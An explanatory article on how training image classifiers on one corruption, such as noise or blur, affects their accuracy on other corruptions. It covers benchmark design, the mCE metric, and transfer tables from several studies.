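# Cross-corruption transfer when image classifiers are trained on one type of corruption

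## Image corruptions, training on them, and how robustness is scored

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows, such as "frog" or "truck". Modern classifiers are neural networks trained on a large set of labelled photographs, most of them sharp and well lit. A network trained only on such photographs makes many more mistakes when the input is grainy, blurred or foggy. One remedy is to add degraded pictures to the training set. A network trained on grainy pictures usually becomes good at classifying them. Cross-corruption transfer is how that training affects the network's accuracy on other corruptions, such as blur or fog, which it sometimes makes worse.

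An image corruption is a change that degrades an image without changing what it shows, such as adding fog to a photo of a frog, so the correct label stays the same. Corruptions differ from adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker computes to fool one network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of corruptions, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst small change.

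Noise, blur, fog and loss of contrast come up most often in work on transfer. Noise is random error in the pixel values, and it looks like film grain or television static. Gaussian noise adds to each pixel a separate random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ (sigma). Cameras produce similar noise in low light. Pixel values usually run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a σ of 0.5 is very large, equal to half the range.

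Blur arises when each camera pixel averages light from overlapping parts of the scene (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016, *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*). Poor focus smears every point into a small disk, and movement during the exposure smears it along a path. Both kinds of blur remove fine detail first and leave broad shapes visible.

Fog adds a pale, uneven haze to the image. In the standard tests, an algorithm for random cloud-like textures generates the haze, so its pattern differs between images. Reducing contrast shifts light and dark areas towards the same middle grey. Both corruptions make the outlines of objects fainter without moving them.

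### The standard test sets

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied 15 types of corruption to the validation images, each at five severity levels, which produced 75 corrupted copies of the set, or 3.75 million images. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes. The 15 corruption types are grouped into four families, and each family has one extra type that researchers can use to tune a method without using the main test.

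| Family | Standard types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus blur, frosted glass blur, motion blur, zoom blur | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturate |

Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, impulse noise sets scattered pixels to extreme values, and speckle noise tends to be larger in brighter pixels. Elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the image. Spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens, and saturate makes colours stronger or weaker.

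The severities range from barely visible to extreme, but severity 3 of one type is not equivalent to severity 3 of another. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet, a 2012 network that Hendrycks and Dietterich use as a baseline, misclassifies 56.5% of images under brightness, 81.9% under fog, 85.3% under contrast and 92.3% under impulse noise. The corruption families are also somewhat questionable. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that such groupings usually follow the design of the benchmark rather than how images form. Contrast and JPEG compression are both "digital", but there is little obvious reason why training on one should help with the other.

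Papers also differ in which corruptions they test. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports CIFAR-10-C results over 15 types, which include speckle noise and Gaussian blur from the extra set but not Gaussian noise or frost. Its ImageNet-C results cover only 12 types because of software problems. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) and some earlier work on networks that adapt while in use score only severity 5. Two averages "on ImageNet-C" may therefore cover different corruption types or severities.

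The benchmarks are still used. *DINOv3* (2025) reports ImageNet-C results for a large vision model trained without labels, which was the most robust to corruptions of the models compared. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, introduced ImageNet-C-bar, which has ten corruptions they chose to be unlike the 15 in ImageNet-C. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tests on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC, the last of which has 12 corruptions based on the 3D structure of scenes.

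### Ways of training on a corruption

The most direct method is to start from random weights and train the network on corrupted images throughout. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, did this with ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network (one that slides small learned filters across the image). They trained one network per distortion on a version of ImageNet with 16 broad classes, drawing the distortion's strength at random from the levels used in the test.

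Fine-tuning, which continues training a network on corrupted images after it has learned from clean ones, takes less compute than training from scratch. Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16, another convolutional network, for only three passes through the training set, using blurred images alone in one run and a mixture of blurred and sharp images in others. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on batches in which half the images had Gaussian noise and half were kept clean to protect accuracy on clean images. The mix of clean and noisy images affects accuracy on other corruptions as well as on clean images.

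Studies also differ in how strong they make the training corruption. Rusak and colleagues tried both fixing the noise's standard deviation, σ, for a whole run and drawing it for each image from a set, such as the five values from 0.08 to 0.38 that ImageNet-C uses for Gaussian noise. Yin and colleagues add noise to every training image but draw σ uniformly between zero and a maximum (0.1 on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on ImageNet), so some images come out almost clean. In *AR2*, Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025) generate training corruptions only at severity 3, then test at all five severities.

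The phrase "trained on noise" thus leaves a lot of room. *Towards Corruption-Agnostic Robust Domain Adaptation* (2021) compares four regimes for Gaussian noise alone:

- clean images throughout;
- a random pick among clean and all five severities;
- a random pick between clean and severity 5;
- severity 5 throughout.

The last three all count as training on Gaussian noise, but the networks they produce may behave differently. Some experiments also train on several corruptions at once. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) applies a corruption of random type and severity to each image. This is closer to what an engineer would do, but makes it harder to tell which training corruption caused a gain or a loss.

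### Reading a transfer table

Geirhos and colleagues present their results in a table with one column per trained network and one row per test condition. The table below uses the same layout with invented numbers. Each cell gives accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the difference in percentage points from the standard model, which is the same network trained without the corruption under study.

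| Tested on | Standard model | Trained on noise | Trained on blur | Trained on fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50 | 85 (+35) | 50 (0) | 44 (−6) |
| Blur | 60 | 66 (+6) | 88 (+28) | 60 (0) |
| Fog | 80 | 65 (−15) | 78 (−2) | 92 (+12) |

In the three-by-three block to the right of the standard model, the diagonal (85, 88, 92) holds each network's score on the corruption it trained on, which is expected to be high. The cells off the diagonal show transfer. Training on noise raises accuracy on blur from 60% to 66%, but training on blur leaves accuracy on noise at 50%. Training on noise also lowers accuracy on fog from 80% to 65%, which is usually called negative transfer.

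The meaningful comparison is with the standard model's score in the same row. The model trained on noise scores about the same on blur (66%) and fog (65%), but the standard model scores 60% on blur and 80% on fog, so noise training improves accuracy on blur and seriously reduces it on fog. Transfer also need not be symmetric. In this table, noise training helps with blur, but blur training has no effect on accuracy on noise. Two runs of the same recipe can easily differ by a point or two, so the 2-point drop on fog after blur training would not be meaningful in an experiment with one network per column.

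### Average accuracy, corruption error and mCE

Researchers usually boil a column of such a table down to one number. Write $E_{k,s}(f)$ for the share of images that network $f$ gets wrong under corruption $k$ at severity $s$, with $K$ corruptions and $S$ severities. Average corruption accuracy is then

$$\text{average accuracy}(f) = 1 - \frac{1}{KS}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{s=1}^{S} E_{k,s}(f).$$

This is the main score in Rusak and colleagues. Their standard ResNet-50 gets 76.1% of clean ImageNet images right and averages 39.2% on ImageNet-C.

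Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a score that allows for some corruptions being harder than others. They divide a network's errors on each corruption by the errors of a reference model $f_0$ on the same corruption. The result is the corruption error (CE), and its average over all corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE). If $\bar{E}_k(f)$ is the error of network $f$ on corruption $k$, averaged over the severities, then

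$$\text{CE}_k(f) = \frac{\bar{E}_k(f)}{\bar{E}_k(f_0)}, \qquad \text{mCE}(f) = \frac{\text{CE}_1(f) + \dots + \text{CE}_K(f)}{K}.$$

Corruption error (CE) is a model's error rate on a corruption divided by AlexNet's. Most papers multiply it by 100, and lower is better. Under Gaussian noise, the standard ResNet-50 of Rusak and colleagues gets 29.3% of images right, so its error is 70.7%. AlexNet's error is 88.6%, so the CE is 100 × 70.7 / 88.6, or about 80. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, ResNet-50 has a mean CE (mCE) of 76.7 over all 15 corruptions.

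Both of those papers use AlexNet as the reference, while Yin and colleagues use the standard model. Under their convention, a standard model scores 100 regardless of its quality, whereas a standard ResNet-50 scores about 77 against AlexNet, so the two kinds of mCE are not on the same scale.

The choice of reference also changes how much each corruption counts. In the invented table, the noise-trained network's error rates on noise, blur and fog are 15%, 34% and 35%, compared with 50%, 40% and 20% for the standard model. With the standard model as reference, the noise-trained network's CEs are 30, 85 and 175, and its mCE is 97, barely better than the standard model's 100. If the denominators are instead AlexNet's real error rates for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and fog (88.6%, 82.0% and 81.9%), the mCE is 43 for the standard model and 34 for the noise-trained one, a cut of more than a fifth.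 The standard model makes few errors on fog, so dividing by its error rate magnifies the loss there, while dividing by AlexNet's much higher rate does not. Average accuracy rises from 63% to 72%, but neither it nor the mCE alone shows that accuracy on fog has fallen from 80% to 65%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which subtracts the error on clean images from every term in the numerator and denominator. It therefore measures how much a network's error rises under corruption rather than its total error. ResNet-50 scores 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100, so most of ResNet-50's advantage in plain mCE comes from its lower error on clean images.

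It also matters whether a single network produced the whole score. Zhang and colleagues report an mCE of 30.4 on CIFAR-10-C, against 42.5 for AugMix, a method that trains on blends of ordinary image edits. But they train a separate network for each of the 15 corruptions and score it on that same corruption, so their figure is the average of the diagonal of a transfer table. The AugMix figure comes from one network tested on all 15 corruptions.

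### Why transfer matters

Transfer matters mainly because nobody knows in advance which corruptions a network will meet in use. If engineers knew, they could train on those corruptions, as Mintun and colleagues observe. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the space of possible distortions is unlimited, so no training set can cover it, and they give the example of a self-driving car that meets a shower of confetti for the first time. Such a car needs robustness that carries over from the corruptions in its training set to others.

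Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions because it would make a network look more robust than it is. Researchers studying transfer deliberately train on one corruption type to see how the network performs on the others, so they need to label their scores carefully. Rusak and colleagues put a result in brackets when the test includes the training corruption, and they report a separate average without the noise family. *BIRD* (2025) handles the problem by training on the 15 standard types and testing on the four extra types.

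When a model is trained on a very large set of web images, it is harder to say which corruptions it has not seen. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, one such set, and easily found pictures with the kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage that ImageNet-C contains. A good ImageNet-C score from a model trained on such data may therefore reflect exposure more than ability to generalise. Exposure has not solved the problem, however. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday image change, including JPEG compression, brightness and contrast, and found the models generally not robust. Measuring transfer from one corruption to another requires knowing what the network saw in training, which is much easier with ImageNet or CIFAR-10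 than with images collected in bulk from the web.

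## Networks trained on one distortion and tested on the rest

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, built the simplest kind of transfer table, with two corruptions. They chose Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur as opposites because noise adds fine detail to an image and blur removes it. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 on clean images from a smaller dataset, then fine-tuned one copy on noisy images and another on blurred images, keeping half of every batch clean. The noise had a σ of up to 100 on the 0–255 pixel scale (0.39 on the 0–1 scale), and the blur had a σ of up to 10 pixels.

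They repeated this for four datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the range of strengths.

| Dataset | Noise test: clean-trained | Noise test: noise-trained | Noise test: blur-trained | Blur test: clean-trained | Blur test: noise-trained | Blur test: blur-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 58 | 79 | 58 | 35 | 40 | 71 |
| Caltech256 | 34 | 54 | 37 | 20 | 19 | 40 |
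| Scene67 | 20 | 49 | 22 | 14 | 17 | 35 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 52 | 77 | 49 | 28 | 30 | 67 |

Training on noise or blur raises accuracy on that corruption by 20 to 39 points, while accuracy on the other changes by between −3 and +5 points. The noise-trained network performs poorly on blur, as Dodge and Karam write, but the clean-trained network does about as badly, so transfer here is close to zero rather than negative. The two corruptions also don't conflict much. In the ImageNet subset, a single network fine-tuned on both scored 77% on noise and 63% on blur, compared with 77% and 67% for the networks trained on only one corruption.

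Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017), in *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks on motion blur, defocus blur, Gaussian noise and a combination of all three. They tested each network only on the corruption it had trained on, so their results don't measure transfer between corruptions. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the first three of five layers worked about as well as fine-tuning all five, which suggests that most of the adjustment happens in those early layers.

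Dodge and Karam found something similar when they combined their clean, noise and blur specialists into one system and made them share layers to save memory. Specialists that shared their later layers and kept separate early ones averaged 47% on Scene67, slightly better than the 43% of fully separate networks. When the specialists shared the early layers instead, including all the convolutional ones, the average fell to 32%. Early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, which noise and blur damage in quite different ways, so adjusting those layers for one would plausibly do little for the other.

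### Nine kinds of image

Geirhos and colleagues produced a much larger table in 2018. Their 16 broad classes, such as dog, car and chair, cover about a fifth of ImageNet and suit a comparison with people, who tend to answer "dog" and not "German shepherd". Guessing among 16 classes gives an accuracy of 6.25%. They trained nine ResNet-50s for 100 passes through the data, one for each kind of image below, and tested every network on all nine kinds:

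- ordinary colour photographs (this network is the standard model);
- greyscale photographs;
- greyscale with reduced contrast;
- low-pass filtering, which is Gaussian blur;
- high-pass filtering, which subtracts a blurred copy from the original and leaves edges and fine detail on a grey background;
- phase noise, which treats the image as a sum of waves and shifts each wave by a random amount, breaking up outlines;
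- rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees;
- salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white;
- uniform noise, which adds to each pixel a random number drawn evenly from a fixed range.

The recipe for the two noises matters for reading the results. Geirhos and colleagues first converted the image to greyscale and cut its contrast to 30%. For a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1, the new value is

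$$x' = 0.3\,x + 0.35,$$

so every pixel lies between 0.35 and 0.65. For uniform noise they then added a random number between $-w$ and $w$ to each pixel and clipped anything below 0 or above 1. The width $w$ took eight values from 0 to 0.9. They chose the 30% contrast so that no clipping occurs up to a width of 0.35, the width behind the scores below. At 0.6 it affects 17.2% of pixels, and at 0.9 it affects 44.4%. For salt-and-pepper noise they started from the same low-contrast greyscale image and replaced each pixel with black or white with probability $p$, which ranged from 0 to 95% and was 20% in the scores below.

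At these settings the two noises are about equally strong. Uniform noise of width 0.35 has a standard deviation of $0.35/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.20. Salt-and-pepper noise at 20% moves a mid-grey pixel by 0.5 one time in five, which gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.5^2}$, or about 0.22. Both are very strong for such a faint picture, which is one objection to the experiment. The main difference is that uniform noise shifts every pixel by a moderate amount, while salt-and-pepper noise leaves 80% of pixels untouched and turns the rest black or white.

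The table gives accuracy in percent, with each network's score on its own kind of image in bold.

| Tested on | People | Colour | Grey | Contrast | Low-pass | High-pass | Phase | Rotation | Salt-and-pepper | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 88.5 | **96.7** | 90.6 | 50.0 | 83.1 | 86.1 | 84.2 | 90.8 | 10.4 | 8.1 |
| Greyscale | 86.6 | 87.8 | **95.6** | 94.1 | 86.2 | 93.2 | 87.8 | 90.5 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
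| Contrast (5%) | 47.6 | 13.1 | 14.2 | **89.4** | 19.6 | 39.8 | 17.1 | 10.2 | 28.6 | 29.0 |
| Low-pass (σ = 7 pixels) | 48.5 | 18.9 | 16.1 | 16.4 | **78.4** | 11.9 | 16.0 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| High-pass (σ = 0.7 pixels) | 49.8 | 21.1 | 24.7 | 29.9 | 11.7 | **92.6** | 27.7 | 8.3 | 10.4 | 20.6 |
| Phase noise (90°) | 57.4 | 23.3 | 28.3 | 31.2 | 27.0 | 46.6 | **81.4** | 24.4 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| Rotation (90°) | 78.5 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 39.9 | 31.8 | 40.4 | 37.7 | **89.0** | 8.5 | 8.0 |
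| Salt-and-pepper (20%) | – | 6.1 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.4 | **79.4** | 6.2 |
| Uniform noise (0.35) | 45.6 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 9.0 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 10.2 | **80.3** |

### How people compare

Every network trained on a single distortion beats the human observers on that distortion, usually by a wide margin: 80.3% against 45.6% on uniform noise, for example, and 89.4% against 47.6% on low contrast. This result was new, since Dodge and Karam had found in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) that people still did better than networks on noisy and blurred images, even after the networks were fine-tuned on those corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues instead trained their networks from scratch.

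The human scores come from a laboratory experiment with 82,880 trials and three to six observers per corruption. Observers saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then a burst of noise meant to stop the brain from processing the picture, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The short exposure made the comparison fairer, since these networks pass each image through their layers only once. Observers practiced for about ten minutes before each experiment, so they had already seen the corruption, but nobody told them which of their answers were right.

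With so little preparation, people scored between 45% and 58% on low contrast, low-pass, high-pass, phase noise and uniform noise, while the standard model scored between 6% and 24% on the same images. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation is possible in principle. The losses in the table need not follow from the well-known theorem that a learner which does better on some inputs must do worse on others. That theorem covers all conceivable inputs, and corrupted photographs of ordinary objects are a tiny part of those. People do reasonably well on all of these corruptions, so the theorem does not rule out a network doing the same.

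### Gains and losses off the diagonal

The largest gains come from high-pass training, which raises accuracy on low contrast from 13.1% to 39.8% and on phase noise from 23.3% to 46.6%. It probably helps with low contrast because subtracting a slightly blurred copy from an image leaves something close to plain grey, so the network learns to work with very faint images.

Training on blurred (low-pass) images lowers accuracy on high-pass images from 21.1% to 11.7%, and training on high-pass images lowers accuracy on blurred images from 18.9% to 11.9%. Blur keeps only coarse shapes and high-pass filtering keeps only fine detail, so each network learns to rely on what the other corruption removes.

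Some of the smaller gains are doubtful, because the standard model was trained on colour images and all the other networks on greyscale ones. Greyscale training alone raises accuracy on rotated images from 36.5% to 43.3%. Low-contrast training seems to help with rotation too, at 39.9%, but it does worse than greyscale training alone. The gains from high-pass training remain when measured against either baseline.

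The two noise columns contain some very low scores. The network trained on uniform noise classifies only 8.1% of clean colour images correctly, against 96.7% for the standard model. However, none of its training images were at full contrast, and even those without noise were at 30%. Its low scores on rotation and phase noise may therefore be due as much to contrast as to noise. Training on low-contrast images could also explain why both noise networks do better than the standard model on low contrast.

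The comparison between the two noises does not have this problem, because both start from the same faint greyscale image. The two also look much alike to a person. Yet the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise gets 10.2% on uniform noise, and the network trained on uniform noise gets 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise, which is no better than guessing.

Scores this close to 6.25% may mean that a network gives nearly every image the same label. Geirhos and colleagues found that a ResNet-152 trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs labelled almost every image with strong uniform noise as a bottle. With equal numbers of test images in each of the 16 classes, a network that labels every image as a bottle scores 6.25%.

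### Training on several corruptions at once

Geirhos and colleagues next trained networks on an even mix of uniform noise and one other kind of image, for 200 passes instead of 100. When the other kind was ordinary colour photographs, the network scored 97.9% on colour images and 84.6% on uniform noise. It also scored 30.8% on phase noise and 38.5% on rotation, slightly better than the standard model. The network trained on noise alone had scored below 9% on both. Most of the accuracy loss in the uniform-noise column therefore comes from leaving out ordinary photographs rather than from training on noise.

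Seven networks still failed on salt-and-pepper noise, scoring between 5.4% and 6.3%, after training on uniform noise together with colour, greyscale, low-contrast, low-pass, high-pass, phase-noise or rotated images.

The mixed networks also did better than the specialists on the corruptions they had trained on. For example, the network trained on blur and uniform noise reached 87.2% accuracy on blur, against 78.4% for the network trained on blur alone. Geirhos and colleagues warn that this may simply reflect the mixed networks' longer training. To check, they trained one network on uniform noise alone for 200 passes, and its accuracy on uniform noise was 89.8%, up from 80.3% after 100 passes. Longer training alone can therefore account for gains of this size.

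The network trained for 200 passes on an even mix of blurred and noisy images saw about as many blurred images as the blur specialist did, but scored 9 points higher on them. The second corruption may have helped, or the network may have benefited from twice as many training steps and a slower reduction of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). A fair test would need a blur specialist trained for 200 passes with half the images clean.

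The last two networks each trained on eight of the nine kinds of image, leaving out one type of noise. Both did well on everything they had trained on. The one trained without salt-and-pepper noise scored 74.9% on blur and 88.2% on low contrast, a few points below the specialists, and 71.5% on uniform noise, 9 points below. On the noise they had not seen, the two networks scored 13.6% (salt-and-pepper) and 11.0% (uniform), while the specialists reach about 80%.

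This is probably the paper's most telling result. A ResNet-50 can clearly handle eight kinds of image at once, including one of the two noises, so lack of capacity is a poor explanation for its failure on the other noise. This amount of variety in training did not solve the problem either. After training on seven other kinds of image and a closely related noise, the network scored only 5 to 7 points above chance.

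### Later tests on ImageNet

This experiment was unusual in using 16 classes, greyscale images and reduced contrast. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* ran a similar test in 2020 under more standard conditions. Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on the full 1,000 classes for 120 passes, using some of the ImageNet-C corruptions singly and in sets, and tested them on the others. They reached much the same conclusion, that robustness to one corruption or set mostly does not carry over to the rest. They add that it sometimes does, but they do not say in which cases in their discussion.

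Taori and colleagues also found a few gains on images with no added corruption. On YTBB-Robust, a set of 2,530 video frames, training on JPEG compression raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points over a plain ResNet-50. Gaussian noise added 4.0 points, pixelation 2.0 and greyscale 1.8. A mixture of Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression added 5.0, less than JPEG compression alone. Video frames are often compressed and slightly noisy, which might explain why JPEG compression and Gaussian noise helped more than pixelation and greyscale, but they do not establish the cause. The gains did not appear consistently on their other sets of natural images.

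All of these experiments used convolutional networks. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, repeated the noise-and-blur test on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. They fine-tuned copies of an ImageNet-trained network on 10,000 images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, at one of three strengths. Fine-tuning on blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to between 72.5% and 75.3%, with the strongest training blur giving the best result. Accuracy on noisy images barely changed. Fine-tuning on noise likewise helped with noise but did almost nothing for blur, and neither had much effect on clean images.

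The test set had only 1,000 images, so a real transfer of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the result agrees with what Dodge and Karam found nine years earlier. It also agrees with the results of Geirhos and colleagues, whose network trained on both colour images and uniform noise scored 16.0% on blur, against 18.9% for the standard model. In all three cases the network was trained on both clean and corrupted images, and transfer between noise and blur was small in either direction.

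Gao and colleagues also compared the features their networks computed for a clean image with those for its blurred copy. They found that the similarity between the two was distributed almost identically before and after fine-tuning on blur, but that the correct class emerged at an earlier layer after fine-tuning. They suggest that fine-tuning improved accuracy without fundamentally changing what the network represents. If so, fine-tuning may have added little that could have helped with noise. Networks trained from scratch could well behave differently.

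*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) reuses the 2018 single-corruption and mixed networks, along with the human responses, to study which classes the networks and the people each confuse.

### What a transfer table leaves unexplained

The table in Geirhos and colleagues shows that transfer fails and roughly how badly. It is less reliable for small effects, since each column is a single network and each row is a single strength of corruption. It also cannot show whether training on blur made the network much worse at handling uniform noise, because the standard model was already guessing, with a score near 6% that could not fall further.

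The table also does not show why some corruptions help each other and others do not. One conference reviewer of the paper by Geirhos and colleagues found its overall conclusion unsurprising, since networks can be expected to do badly on data they were not trained for. The reviewer asked why networks generalise to some types of noise and not to others, and was surprised that those trained on colour photographs did so well on greyscale ones.

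How similar two distortions look is evidently a poor guide to transfer between them. High-pass and low-contrast images do not look especially alike, but training on one helps considerably with the other. The gain in the reverse direction is much smaller, from 21.1% to 29.9%. The two types of noise look almost the same, but training on either does not help with the other at all. A similarity measure meant to predict transfer has to get both cases right, and it will miss the asymmetry if it gives the same number in both directions.

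Grouping corruptions by name does not work either, since salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise would both be grouped as "noise". Blur is a useful second case because blurs differ mainly in the shape of the smear.

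## Networks trained on one blur and tested on other blurs

A blur's kernel is the shape of its smear, written as a small grid of weights that add up to one. Blurring a sharp image $I$ with a kernel $k$ means replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, an operation known as convolution:

$$B(x, y) = \sum_{i,j} k(i, j)\, I(x - i,\; y - j).$$

In 2016, Vasiljevic and colleagues compared three main kinds of blur kernel. For defocus they used a disk with equal weights inside a radius $r$ and zero outside, and for steady motion a straight line one pixel wide. For camera shake they used random curves of uneven brightness that fit in a 17-by-17 grid. They blurred images whose shorter side was 384 pixels. In the experiments below, they then shrank that side to 256 pixels, so each blur reached the network at two-thirds of its stated size.

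### What each kernel removes

A blur kernel lowers the contrast between light and dark stripes in an even pattern, and fine stripes generally lose more contrast than broad ones. *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025) describes how lens makers measure sharpness by the share of contrast that survives at each spatial frequency. This share is the size of the kernel's Fourier transform at that frequency. The transform breaks a pattern down into waves.

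Take a horizontal line kernel of length $L$ pixels and vertical stripes that repeat $u$ times per pixel (so $u = 1/8$ means one light and one dark stripe every 8 pixels). The surviving share of contrast is

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi L u)}{L \sin(\pi u)}\right|.$$

Horizontal blur leaves the contrast of horizontal stripes unchanged because it smears each stripe along its own length. A disk kernel blurs equally in all directions. The table gives the remaining contrast for idealised kernels.

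| Kernel | Vertical stripes, every 16 pixels | Horizontal stripes, every 16 pixels | Vertical stripes, every 8 pixels | Horizontal stripes, every 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal line, length 8 | 64% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Disk, radius 4 | 72% | 72% | 18% | 18% |
| Disk, radius 8 | 18% | 18% | 7% | 7% |

The line kernel erases the finer vertical stripes and leaves equally fine horizontal ones sharp. A camera-shake path runs in several directions, so it usually removes some detail in each, but unevenly.

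### Training on defocus or camera shake

Vasiljevic and colleagues ran their three passes of fine-tuning with several mixtures of images. For the camera-shake network, 20% of the training images were sharp and the rest were each blurred with one of 10,000 random shake kernels, none of which appeared in the test. The scores below are top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images whose true class is among the network's five best guesses out of 1,000 classes.

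| Tested on | Original network | Sharp + defocus 4 | Sharp + defocus 2, 4, 6, 8 | Sharp + defocus 8 | Defocus 8 only | Sharp + camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 91.4 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 16.1 | 90.6 |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.5 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 85.4 | 67.0 | 87.8 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 88.4 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 73.2 | 80.8 | 79.6 | 60.5 | 88.8 |
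| Horizontal motion, length 8 | 83.3 | 81.1 | 80.7 | 80.6 | 28.0 | 88.5 |

Camera-shake training transfers well to both of the other blurs. It raises accuracy on heavy defocus by 21 points and on horizontal motion by 5, out of only about 8 that could be recovered. Training on sharp and heavily defocused images raises accuracy on camera shake by 11 points, about half the gain in the other direction, and lowers accuracy on horizontal motion by nearly 3.

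That loss is small but probably real. With 50,000 test images, the choice of images would shift these figures by only a few tenths of a point, and all three networks trained on a mixture of sharp and defocused images lost between 2 and 3 points.

### Why the direction of a blur could matter

Vasiljevic and colleagues think the likely cause is that motion blur removes fine detail along one direction only, while defocus blur removes it in all directions. The rest of this paragraph is inference from that idea, not a finding of their paper. A network that sees many defocused images may learn to ignore fine detail, because those images contain little of it. A horizontally smeared photograph still has plenty of fine detail in the vertical direction, which such a network would ignore.

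The network trained only on heavy defocus fits this account well. It does worst on sharp images (16.1%) and next worst on horizontal motion (28.0%), the two kinds of image that keep the most detail. The networks trained on mixtures fit less well, because they still classify about 91% of sharp images correctly and so can't have stopped using fine detail altogether. Perhaps they learned to use fine detail when it is present in every direction and coarse shapes when it is missing in every direction, neither of which is the case in a horizontally smeared image.

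Camera-shake training would avoid the problem because its kernels leave different amounts of detail in different directions from one image to the next. But it also used 10,000 kernels, compared with at most four disks, so the benefit could come from the number of kernels rather than their shape. The network trained on four disk sizes provides a partial test. It saw the same 20% share of sharp images as the camera-shake network, and it did only about a point better on camera shake than the network trained on one large disk, and no better on motion. Adding more sizes of the same shape evidently does little for other shapes. Training on thousands of disks, or on line kernels at many angles, would separate the two explanations better.

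### Lens faults as training kernels

Real lenses produce more complicated kernels than a disk. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, simulated eight lens faults, including coma and astigmatism, which blur more in some directions than in others. They matched the kernels in size to the disks of ImageNet-C's defocus blur, then ranked 70 networks by accuracy on each blur. The rankings for disks and lens faults were only weakly correlated, with an average rank correlation of about 0.28 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation). A network's score on disk blur therefore poorly predicts how it ranks on real lens blur, even when the blurs are similarly strong.

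They also trained five networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, blending each training image in random proportions with a copy blurred by one of the lens kernels. The training kernels did not include the disk. The table gives the change in accuracy at severity 3, in percentage points, compared with the same network trained without the blur.

| Tested on | DenseNet161 | EfficientNet | MobileNet | ResNet101 | ResNeXt50 |
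|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens faults (average of four tests) | +29.5 | +14.4 | +14.8 | +22.0 | +30.9 |
| Defocus (disk) | +18.5 | +6.8 | +9.9 | +17.7 | +24.2 |
| Motion blur | +7.1 | +6.4 | +4.9 | +12.3 | +14.9 |
| Gaussian noise | +14.8 | +15.1 | +4.1 | +1.6 | +13.3 |
| JPEG compression | +1.6 | +3.5 | +1.4 | +1.9 | +1.4 |
| Fog | +12.9 | +11.6 | +11.5 | +1.1 | +6.9 |
| Contrast | +8.5 | +8.3 | +12.2 | +1.3 | +5.5 |
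| Brightness | +2.7 | +3.7 | +3.6 | −2.6 | −2.9 |

In all five networks, accuracy improves less on the unseen disk blur than on the lens faults, but it still improves a lot. Accuracy on motion blur also improves, as expected from the argument about direction, because the training kernels are partly directional.

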